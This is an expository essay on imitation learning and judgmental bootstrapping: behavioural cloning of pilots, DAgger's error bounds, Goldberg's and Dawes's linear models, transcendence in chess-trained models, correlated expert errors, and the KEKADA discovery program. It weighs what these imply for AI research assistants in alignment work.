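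Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that experts could supply good examples. They cited a 1976 soybean test in which the expert's rules were 83% accurate and the induced rules over 99%. They added that no method can express a rule without suitable features. Both Expert-Ease and an expert writing rules by hand would have needed a feature recording whether *x* equals *y*. Michie declared that he was a director of the company that supplied Expert-Ease.

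Their reply is convincing about the features, but it does not remove the need for experts. Somebody who understood soybeans had to decide that yellow rings around leaf spots were worth recording. The reply also does little to answer Bloomfield's worry about new cases, because the soybean tests used plants much like those in the training set.

### Learning to fly

Diagnosing a plant takes one decision, but flying an aircraft takes hundreds, and each one affects the situation the pilot faces next. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie trained programs to imitate pilots from records of their flying. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes this work in detail.

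Three people each flew the same route 30 times in a simulator. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew straight, turned right, turned back towards the runway, lined up with it and landed. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged 20 values, including speed, altitude, the angle of the aircraft and the positions of the controls. Each flight produced up to 1,000 records, and there were about 90,000 in total.

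The researchers had to match each action with the situation that prompted it. Pilots take at least a second to react to something sudden, and they often prepare for events in advance. The researchers could not tell exactly what a pilot had responded to, so they paired each action with the state of the aircraft a short time earlier.

The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot because their styles differed. For example, a pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting either the throttle or the elevators, the flaps on the tail that tilt the nose up and down. They also divided the flight into seven stages. For each stage, an induction program called C4.5 built four decision trees, one for each control. A decision tree is a series of tests that ends in an action. In one pilot's tree for take-off, if the nose was more than 4 degrees up, the autopilot kept the stick level. If the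 nose was lower and the aircraft was moving, it pulled the stick back hard.

Pilots are inconsistent, so the first trees had many branches that fitted only stray movements. The researchers cut branches until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest tree that still worked.

The finished autopilots could fly the whole route, including the landing, but the researchers had helped considerably by defining the stages and hand-writing the code that switched between them. The autopilots had learned how to react within each stage, but not the plan that connected the stages.

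### Poles, cranes and the clean-up effect

Other experiments cloned the behavior of people balancing a pole on a moving cart, operating a crane or flying a simulated F-16 fighter. Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* reviews this work and describes a pole-balancing experiment that compares cloning with explanation.

Eight students tried to balance a simulated pole on a cart while moving the cart to the middle of a track. They saw only four changing bars on a screen and did not know what they were controlling. Two who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their method as a computer program. After about a week they had many versions of about 30 lines each, none of which could complete the task. A one-line weighted sum of the four values on the screen was enough to complete it. The students reported that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably not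 aware of.

One of the students, Andrej Zalar, later ran a learning program on two ten-second recordings of himself and got several controllers that worked. The comparison with his handwritten programs is not quite fair, because by then he knew that the system was a pole and cart, could see it on the screen and had tried to give a clean demonstration. Although the clone could do the task, it was a poor description of how Zalar did it, because it changed the direction of its push about five times as often as he did.

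Crane operators had similar trouble explaining how they worked. Urbančič and Bratko asked them for instructions that a beginner or a program could follow, but no program based on the instructions worked. The instructions were still useful because they showed what the operators paid attention to. The operators mostly described trends, such as a swing that was about to reach its highest point, rather than exact values.

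In all these tasks, researchers sometimes found that a clone controlled the system better than the person it had copied, which they called the clean-up effect. The flight clones flew very smoothly, and the F-16 autopilot, which combined 72 learned behaviours, controlled the aircraft more tightly than its pilot had. Bain and Sammut attribute the effect to pruning, which removed the pilot's lapses of attention and the corrections that followed them. Such lapses vary from moment to moment, so they tend to cancel out over many examples.

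The effect was limited. Bratko writes that researchers observed it only occasionally. The clones also did the same things their pilots had been trying to do, but more steadily, and under the same flying conditions.

### Brittle clones

Behavioural clones often failed when conditions changed. Bain and Sammut write that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data. Bratko adds that a given set of recordings was not guaranteed to produce a working clone.

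MYCIN's rule about tetracycline left out the reason for the rule, and the flight clones similarly had no representation of a goal. They had only a set of reactions to situations their pilots had been in, whereas a pilot who is blown off course still knows where the runway is and can find another way to reach it.

Clones learned from recorded behaviour were also hard to read. The one for landing was 8,542 lines of code. To make clones simpler, Bain and Sammut separated what the pilot was aiming for from how the controls affect the aircraft, and learned each part from the recordings. This cut the landing clone to 680 lines. The shorter clone made a reasonable approach to the runway but could not yet land as well as the older one. In *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, Suc and Bratko similarly learned the operator's intended path separately from the machine's behaviour, and report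 that this usually worked better than copying actions directly. Urbančič (2001) credits their method with bringing clones closer to how people think about a task, in terms of goals and subgoals.

Another remedy was to bring the expert back. In a system called Parvaz, a trainer watched the autopilot fly and stepped in when it went wrong. The trainer could pause the flight, compare the current instrument readings with those that had led to the faulty rule, and point out the important differences. Parvaz then turned these into an exception to the rule. The trainer could also take over the controls and demonstrate. People gave rules for most of the flight, but some found it easier to demonstrate the difficult parts, especially landing. By combining the two methods, even people who had never used a flight simulator built working autopilots.

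### Why small errors grow

A clone learns from the situations its expert got into. When it makes a mistake, it may enter a situation the expert would have avoided, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the clone chooses the wrong action with probability ε in situations like those in the recordings. In the worst case, it gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε, and that mistake spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps, counting the step itself. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

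$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

As long as mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the task makes the expected number of wrong steps about four times as large.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a more general limit of ε*T*² on the extra penalty from using the clone instead of the expert, where each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. This limit is about twice as high because ε is an average over the whole task, so the clone's mistakes might all come near the beginning, where they do the most damage.

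With an error rate of 0.01 on a task of 100 steps, a clone that recovered from each mistake immediately would get about one step wrong. If its mistakes were spread evenly but it never recovered, it would get about 37 wrong. The formula above gives 50 because it ignores the chance that an earlier mistake has already happened. If the clone always made its one mistake at the first step and never recovered, it would get all 100 wrong. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which the same error rate leads to about 29 mistakes. Clones with the same 99% accuracy on the expert's recordings can therefore perform very differently when they act for themselves.

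### Correcting the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed the algorithm DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to deal with this. It starts with ordinary cloning. The clone then attempts the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the original recordings, trains a new clone on all of them, and repeats. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the clone's mistakes lead to.

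With enough rounds, the extra cost of using the clone is at most about

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N$$

plus a constant that does not depend on the length of the task. Here ε_N is the lowest error rate that any available controller could achieve on the situations collected over all *N* rounds. The symbol *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

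Suppose ε_N is also 0.01 in the 100-step example. If the expert could repair any mistake in one step, the limit would be about one extra wrong step, ignoring the constant. If repairs took five steps, the limit would be about five. But if a mistake could ruin the rest of the task whatever the expert did, *u* would be 100 and the limit would be no better than for ordinary cloning.

The guarantee also requires that the expert be available to answer questions about the clone's situations, and that some controller of the chosen type be able to imitate those answers well. ε_N may be larger than ε, because the clone can get into stranger situations than the expert does. The proof also assumes a measure of error with a single lowest point that training can reliably find. Large neural networks do not meet this condition, so for them the result is only a guide.

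Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a floating track. A person steered, and the program learned to predict the steering from a small image of the screen. With ordinary cloning, more laps of data did not reduce falls. The laps were very similar, so they contained little about how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

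In the platform game *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the ordinary clone had no examples of how to escape when it was right against one, and it often got stuck there. DAgger collected such examples, and its best version travelled about 3,030 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

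Correction helped much less in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. Ordinary cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. The only earlier decision the program used was its guess at the previous letter, so a mistake did little to change its next input. A language model working on a long project is more like the program driving the kart, because everything it has written becomes part of the situation it deals with next.

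### Records of research

Suppose an AI assistant is testing whether a training method reduces deception, and it mislabels some of the data early on. An experienced researcher might notice that the results look slightly odd, check the labels and start again. Papers usually omit failed attempts, so a model trained on papers would have many examples of how to use good data but few of how to spot bad data.

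The gap is probably smaller for programming than for choosing research questions. Language models also learn from bug reports and help forums, which contain many mistakes and their fixes. But researchers rarely publish how they decided to abandon a promising idea. Alignment research involves many such decisions, and recordings of researchers at work would help models learn to make them only if the recordings included the failed attempts.

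Work from 2025 on long computer tasks shows similar patterns. In *OpenCUA*, Wang and colleagues recorded people doing about 22,600 tasks on ordinary computers. Training a model on pairs of screens and actions brought only limited gains, even with more data. The model did better when a language model added written reasoning to each step, including reflection on earlier mistakes. The language model wrote this reasoning afterward, so it may not match what the person was thinking.

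In *SWE-smith*, Yang and colleagues trained a model to fix software bugs by imitating about 5,000 successful attempts by a stronger model. More than a quarter of the new model's attempts contained a run of at least ten repetitive actions, such as looking through a file piece by piece, compared with under 4% of the stronger model's. The repetition resembles Mario stuck against an obstacle, although a weaker model might also repeat itself for other reasons.

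Neither experiment used records of research projects. A research assistant might also do better than the worst case, because it can reread its work and a colleague can review it. If a reviewer restored the project to a sound state after every ten steps, the 37 wrong steps in the earlier example would fall to about five. This assumes that the reviewer notices every mistake, and a badly chosen research question is much harder to notice than a program that crashes.

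DAgger-style correction would also take far more of the expert's time than it did in the racing game. The twenty laps there come to little more than an hour of driving, with five steering decisions a second. An alignment researcher correcting a research assistant would have to understand each half-finished project well enough to say what should happen next, and might not find out for months whether the advice was right.

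## When a copy outperforms the people it was copied from

Programs cloned from pilots' behavior sometimes controlled an aircraft more steadily than the pilots did. Psychologists had found something similar in the 1960s, when simple formulas fitted to people's decisions proved more accurate than the people. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, named this "bootstrapping", after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) counts such a formula as a type of expert system, although its builders infer it from the expert's decisions instead of asking the expert for rules.

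A copy of one expert can improve on that expert by being more consistent. A copy of many experts can also combine what they know. Neither advantage corrects a mistake that nearly all the experts make.

### Copying one psychologist

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, considered a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has to judge how much danger each caller is in, but only occasionally learns what happened afterwards. Without reliable records of outcomes, nobody can fit a statistical formula to predict them. Goldberg wondered whether a formula fitted to the psychologist's own judgements might still be more accurate than the psychologist. Boredom, tiredness and distraction make people judge the same case differently on different days, which can only make them less accurate. A formula that captured the psychologist's usual method without this variation might therefore do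 better.

To test this, he needed a task with known answers. He used judgements that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had separately diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic (out of touch with reality) or clearly neurotic (disturbed but in touch with it).

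For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best predicted the psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured how well the ratings and the formula's results each correlated with the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

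The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses. The formulas averaged 0.31, and 86% of them were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, 79% of the formulas were still more accurate than their psychologists. Many clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, so the task should have suited people better than a weighted sum.

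The improvement was small, however, and did not appear in every sample. In one of the seven patient samples, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical formula only 0.13. The task was also hard for any method. Even the best possible weighted sum, fitted directly to the diagnoses, reached only 0.46.

### The lens model equation

Goldberg used an equation from the "lens model", a framework for comparing people's judgements with the truth, to work out when a formula should beat the person it copies. The judge's accuracy is

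$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

The equation uses two weighted sums of the same scores. The first best predicts the true diagnoses, and *R*ₑ is its correlation with them. The second is Goldberg's formula for the judge, which best predicts the judge's ratings, and *R*ₛ is its correlation with those ratings. *G* is the correlation between the two sums, and it is high if the judge weights the scores in roughly the right way.

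*C* is the correlation between the remainders left after subtracting each weighted sum from the diagnoses or ratings it predicts. It is positive if a judge notices real patterns that no weighted sum can express, and close to zero if the remainder in the ratings is only noise.

The formula's own accuracy is simply *GR*ₑ, because it is perfectly consistent and has no remainder. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from the formula's gives the formula's advantage:

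$$\Delta = G R_e (1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_s^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

The formula gains from being consistent and loses from leaving out the judge's more complicated insights. Goldberg calculated this gain and loss for the typical psychologist and for a "composite judge", whose rating of each patient was the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
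| *G* | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| *R*ₑ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| *R*ₛ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| *C* | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the formula | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For the typical psychologist, the gain is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.072. The loss is 0.08 × 0.64 × 0.89, or about 0.046. The formula should outperform the psychologist by about 0.026, which matches Goldberg's measured difference of 0.028 apart from rounding.

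For the average of all 29 psychologists, the gain shrinks to about 0.036 and the loss grows to about 0.052, so the formula does slightly worse than the people. Different psychologists' random errors seldom coincide, so averaging their ratings had already removed most of the noise. The formula had little noise left to remove, but it still discarded the insights that a weighted sum cannot express.

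Fitting a formula to one person's judgments and averaging many people's judgments thus remove much the same noise. Averaging worked better here, with the psychologists' averaged judgments scoring 0.35 and the typical formula 0.31, but it required all 29 psychologists to judge every patient.

Other studies gave mixed results. Armstrong describes one in which 98 psychology students predicted the first-year grades of 110 graduate students. Most of the formulas fitted to an individual psychology student's predictions were more accurate than the combined forecast of all 98. But when 16 sales managers predicted which insurance agents would succeed, a formula fitted to the group's predictions was no better than the managers' combined forecast.

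### How much of the judge is in the formula

Goldberg's result has held up fairly well. Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 formulas. The tasks included judging heart disease and forecasting share prices and the weather. On average, the formula's correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher than the judge's, and it was higher in 42 of the 52 tasks.

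The benefit to experts is less clear. The average improvement was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems in the studies that allowed it, the overall gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained slightly more than novices. The corrected figure estimates the gain with ideal measurements, so a user would probably see a gain closer to 0.07.

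The usual explanation, which Dawes himself had argued in 1971, was that the formula extracted the expert's sound principles from inconsistent behaviour. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote that he had been wrong. He had asked a research assistant to build formulas with random weights. The assistant fixed only the direction of each score, so that better past grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. For each task they made 10,000 formulas and averaged their accuracy.

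*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the results for five tasks, again as correlations with the true answer.

| Task | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
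| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse, set by the experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than weights copied from the judges in three of the five tasks, and almost as well in Goldberg's. The copied weights had a clear advantage only in the ellipse task, where people had practised for days and learned the right answer after each attempt. Equal weights did better than the copied weights in all five tasks.

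Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same scores usually rank people in a similar order. Suppose *X* and *Y* are unrelated scores with the same spread. The sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* weight them in opposite ways, yet the correlation between the two sums is 0.8. If *X* and *Y* tend to rise together, as test scores and grades do, that correlation is higher.

So a formula could beat the judge without capturing much of the judge's skill. The experts contributed their knowledge of which features to look at and whether each was a good or a bad sign. Dawes illustrates this with a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system. Doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients, recorded several features of each sample and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the survival times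 could predict this from the features they had recorded.

The random formulas suggest a test for any AI trained to copy expert judgement. Suppose a developer trains a model on one researcher's ratings of research proposals, and the model predicts project success better than the researcher does. The developer can then compare the model with a checklist that gives every item equal weight. If the checklist does just as well, the improvement came from consistency rather than from learning the researcher's taste.

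All these comparisons also gave the person and the formula the same information. In Meehl's standard example of what a formula can miss, a formula for predicting horse races may have no term for a broken leg, but anybody at the track can see that the horse is lame. Armstrong reports that researchers had not found such omissions a serious problem in practice. However, the tasks they studied mostly involved many similar cases, such as loan applicants or students, and research projects differ from one another much more.

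### Why an exact copy cannot beat the best expert

The formulas copied one judge at a time, whereas a language model learns from many people at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when such a model can do better than all of them. They use the word "transcendence" for a model that outperforms the best of the experts who produced its training data. If the experts are *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, the trained model is *f̂*, and *R* is the average score on a test, the condition is

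$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The model has to beat the best single expert over the whole test. Beating the average expert is not enough.

In the basic setting, every expert is equally likely to answer each kind of question, and the model has unlimited data. Imitation training then teaches the model to give each answer the average of the probabilities the experts give it. If the model chooses answers according to these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. For example, a model that perfectly imitated three experts scoring 50, 60 and 70 would score 60 on average.

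The model can do better at a lower temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its answers. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer as often as its probability implies. As the temperature falls towards zero, it picks the most probable answer more and more often. A low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the experts. If seven experts in ten would give one answer and three would give another, the model gives the majority's answer 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost always at a very low temperature.

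Suppose three experts answer two-way questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

The vote is right 64.8% of the time, although no expert is right more than 60% of the time. With five such experts it is right about 68% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

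This calculation assumes that each expert would give the same answer if asked again. If an expert's mistakes vary instead, a model trained on that expert alone can outperform them. Someone with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly will, over many attempts at the same question, give the right answer more often than the wrong one. A model that has learned these frequencies and always chooses the more common answer would be right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for an expert who usually chooses the best answer but sometimes picks one at random. The clean-up effect in flight clones and the improvement in Goldberg's study probably have the same cause.

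### Chess models and their teachers

Chess is a convenient test because players have ratings. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes a family of programs that imitate players at particular levels. Each version played above the level it had learned from. The version based on players rated around 1100 played like a committee of such players.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They took games from Lichess, a free chess website, and trained separate models on players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game move by move, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program.

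The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. At a temperature of 1, they did not outperform the players they were trained on, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

Most of the benefit came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games played by the weakest model. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is expected if weak players usually make sensible moves and then ruin the game with a blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so no particular blunder gets many votes.

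Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed to outperform the players it learned from because those players were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They found that players' moves became less varied as the maximum rating rose, which supports this explanation. However, they could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, which excluded most of the middle of the game. The models were also small and had to follow the game without a board, so these limitations might have kept them near 1500 whichever players they learned from.

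Even the successful models only did what some of the people they were copied from could already do, but more reliably. Zhang and colleagues note that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Removing scattered mistakes is only one way to outperform a group of experts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. To study these, they built a large collection of facts about fictional people and places, so that a language model could not have learned any beforehand. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about these facts, and the researchers trained a model on the paragraphs.

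Skill denoising works by majority vote. In one test, each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered. If 20 experts name the right city and the other 80 name dozens of different wrong ones, the right city still gets the most votes. The simulation made the experts' errors independent, which is the most favourable case for a vote.

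Skill selection means relying on whoever knows the subject, and it works when people write mostly about things they understand. Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time about law and 50% about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that imitates this text exactly will score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%.

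The model beats both of them even at a temperature of 1, because the experts no longer have equal shares of the text on every subject. If they did, it would score 70%, as they do. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts *a* and *b*, an exact imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g_x(a)-g_x(b))\big] > 0$$

For a question *x*, *r*ₓ is how well an expert does on it, *g*ₓ is that expert's share of the text about it, and 𝔼 is the average over all the questions in the test. The condition is that whoever writes more about a subject tends to be better at it. In the example, law and cryptography questions both give 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the condition holds.

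In the simulation, experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model answered almost every question correctly. It did worse as the experts wrote more about subjects they did not understand.

Later work in chess also found a benefit from specialisation. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a combination of models, each fine-tuned on the games of one grandmaster. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the combination scored 15.0 points higher than the model it started from, while the strongest model fine-tuned on one player gained 11.5. It also beat otherwise identical combinations of models trained on randomly shuffled games, so the benefit came from more than having several models. But these comparisons are between models, so they do not show that the combination played better than the grandmasters.

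Skill generalisation means combining facts from several experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. For example, one expert might know who somebody's mother is and another where she was born. Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model could connect such facts to name the mother's birthplace. The model had seen similar two-step answers, but only where one expert knew both facts.

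These questions were much harder. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with the 20% that simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored. Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised its score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step, such as the mother's name, it scored more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing this step down turns the problem into skill selection, because some expert knows the answer to each part.

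The model in this last test had only one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the leading models of 2026 combine facts. The order of difficulty is more informative. To combine facts, the model needed examples of facts being combined, and the experts could supply only a limited number.

Abreu and colleagues add that their framework does not cover "skill discovery". In all three cases, the experts already have the necessary knowledge between them. Finding something that none of them knows requires another source of information, such as search combined with a reward for results that work.

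### Mistakes that most experts make

A shared error is a mistake that most source experts make in the same direction. If three experts are each right 60% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 60% of the time.

Partly shared errors also limit how accurate a vote can be. Suppose experts answer questions with two possible answers, and on one question in five they all believe the same wrong answer. On the other questions, each expert is independently right 75% of the time, so each is right 60% of the time overall. A vote among 101 of them would get almost all of the other questions right, for a total of about 80%, compared with 98% when all their errors were independent. Adding more experts could not raise the total above 80%.

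Voting lowers accuracy when experts are more likely to be wrong than right. If each of three experts independently has a 40% chance of answering a two-way question correctly, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and that figure falls towards zero as more experts join. A model that imitated them exactly, sampled at a temperature of 1, would still be right 40% of the time.

Armstrong describes an early example from farming. In 1917, a researcher named Hughes reported asking experts to rate 500 ears of maize to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula fitted to their ratings matched them closely, but its predictions had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The formula showed that the experts had put too much weight on ear length. Consulting more of these experts would not have helped, and their agreement would have made the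 ratings look more trustworthy than they were.

Consistency can make a shared error worse. In a study of Israeli conscripts, interviewers rated how likely each man was to succeed in the army, and the researchers checked the ratings against later disciplinary problems. The interviewers favoured independent men, although there was little reason to expect independence to prevent such problems. The formulas that imitated the interviewers applied this preference every time and were slightly less accurate, with a correlation of 0.216 compared with 0.230. The difference is tiny, but in most of the studies Armstrong reviews, the formulas were more accurate than the people they imitated.

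Peer review may be a more serious case. Armstrong cites experiments in which academic reviewers were biased against new findings, especially surprising and important ones. He remarks that researchers with such findings should hope peer review is unreliable, because then they might eventually get published. A perfectly consistent copy of the typical reviewer would reject their papers every time.

### A small field whose members read one another

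Alignment research is a fairly small field, and its researchers learn from many of the same papers and discussions. They probably make some mistakes independently, such as forgetting a control experiment or misreading a result. A model trained on their work could make fewer of these mistakes than any one of them. But if they all pick up a mistaken assumption from the same paper, it will appear in all their work, and the model will probably learn it too.

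A standard result in statistics shows how quickly such common influences reduce the value of a large group. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If *ρ* is 0.3, a hundred researchers are equivalent to about three independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than four. If *ρ* is 0.1, a hundred are equivalent to about nine. The correlation among alignment researchers' errors is hard to measure because, on the field's fuzzy questions, nobody has answers to check their opinions against. Farmers could eventually weigh the harvest, but a claim about how a future AI system will behave may be untestable until the system exists.

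Specialisation helps to some extent. A researcher who studies the inner workings of models probably writes more about that than about government policy, so a model could learn each subject from people who specialise in it. This is less likely to work for broad questions, such as which research direction is most promising, because almost everyone in the field has an opinion and no group is clearly the most expert.

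A language model also learns from people outside alignment research. Statisticians, security engineers and psychologists have long thought about misleading tests and deceptive behaviour, and they are less likely to share the field's assumptions. Their knowledge could help a model notice a mistake that alignment researchers have missed. To do so, it would have to connect ideas from different fields in ways that few people have, which is skill generalisation. Fine-tuning on alignment papers would still push the model towards what the field usually writes.

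Low temperature strengthens a model's tendency to give the majority's answer. This suits routine work, where the most common method is usually sound. On an unsolved problem, the right idea may come from a small minority, and a model that always gives the majority's answer would never suggest it. Developers could sample many different answers at a higher temperature, but they would need a way other than voting to tell which of the unusual ones are good.

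Another possibility is to copy only the best researchers. The formula for one of Goldberg's 29 psychologists scored 0.43, well above the 0.35 of the whole group's average. But he could identify that psychologist only because he had the diagnoses. When he tried using agreement with the group instead, he found that psychologists who agreed closely with it had formulas about as accurate as the group, while those who disagreed had formulas that were either much better or much worse. A developer choosing an alignment researcher to copy would have the same problem, because in a small field a good reputation may partly reflect agreement with everyone else.

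## Copying the reasoning of one particular researcher

A developer who found a good alignment researcher to copy would still have to decide what to copy. INTERNIST-I and the Dipmeter Advisor each encoded mainly one person's knowledge of familiar kinds of problems. An AI research assistant would need to copy how someone investigates a problem that nobody has solved.

In the 1980s, Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University tried to copy the reasoning of the biochemist Hans Krebs in a program called KEKADA. They described it in *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988) and *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (1990).

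### KEKADA and Hans Krebs

In 1932 Krebs discovered how the liver makes urea, which carries waste nitrogen out of the body. Ornithine, an amino acid, combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to form citrulline. Citrulline takes up more ammonia and becomes arginine, which then splits into urea and ornithine. Because the ornithine is reused, a small amount can help make a large amount of urea.

The historian Frederic Holmes had reconstructed the path to this discovery from Krebs's laboratory notebooks and interviews with him. Kulkarni and Simon based KEKADA's rules on Holmes's account, which recorded what Krebs did from one experiment to the next. A published paper would have left out that record.

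KEKADA starts from a surprising result. It generates possible explanations, chooses one and proposes experiments to test it. Before each experiment, it sets an expected range for the result. If the range for urea production is 2 to 10 and the user reports a rate of 20, the program abandons its current line of work and investigates the new surprise.

The program has several strategies for investigating a surprising result. It can try to make the effect larger, or test whether similar substances produce it too. It can leave out one ingredient at a time to find out which are necessary. If the effect comes from a process with several steps, the program can examine each step separately. It can also look for a connection with another surprising result that involves the same substance.

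Kulkarni and Simon show how these strategies led KEKADA to another of Krebs's discoveries, the reaction that produces glutamine. The program began with the surprising fact that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney tissue. It tried to magnify the effect and failed, then tested other amino acids. After four of them produced ammonia, it concluded that amino acids in general do.

KEKADA went on to measure the reaction in more amino acids, and glutamic acid gave less of one product than expected. It then proposed adding arsenite, a poison that blocks certain reactions, and predicted that the amount of ammonia would stay the same. The amount rose instead. One possible explanation was that a side reaction had been consuming some of the ammonia. The program proposed combining glutamic acid with ammonia, which produced glutamine.

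### Why rediscovery is weak evidence

KEKADA also rediscovered the urea cycle, the structure of alcohol, and the fact that switching on a current in one coil can produce a current in another. Kulkarni and Simon list 43 heuristics, or rules of thumb, 28 of which are not specific to any field. The program used 31 of the 43 on more than one problem, so its builders had not written a separate script for each discovery.

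KEKADA had a lot of help. The user supplied the experimental results and chose between goals or methods where the historical record did not settle the matter (Kocabas 1991, *Computational models of scientific discovery*). The program's background knowledge came from an account of the discovery it was supposed to make, so its builders already knew which of the many facts known in 1932 were relevant. Krebs had to work that out.

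*Recent Work in Computational Scientific Discovery* (Darden 1997) describes a general difficulty in building a program to reproduce a scientist's discovery. The program must be able to make the discovery, but the builder's description of the problem must not already contain the answer, which would make the discovery trivial. A successful program gives a "how possibly" account, meaning that its strategies could have led to the discovery, whether or not the scientist used them.

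A rediscovery is weak evidence for a program's heuristics if poor heuristics would probably have produced it too. A builder who knows the answer can keep adjusting the program until it reaches it, so even poor heuristics will probably succeed eventually. A problem the builder had never seen would be a much better test.

The selection of heuristics was also biased, because a program built from the record of one discovery contains mainly what that discovery needed. When Kulkarni and Simon compared KEKADA with real scientists, they found that the scientists also used heuristics that had not helped on these problems but would help on many others. This was one reason they concluded that KEKADA, in its existing form, would not be a good experimental scientist.

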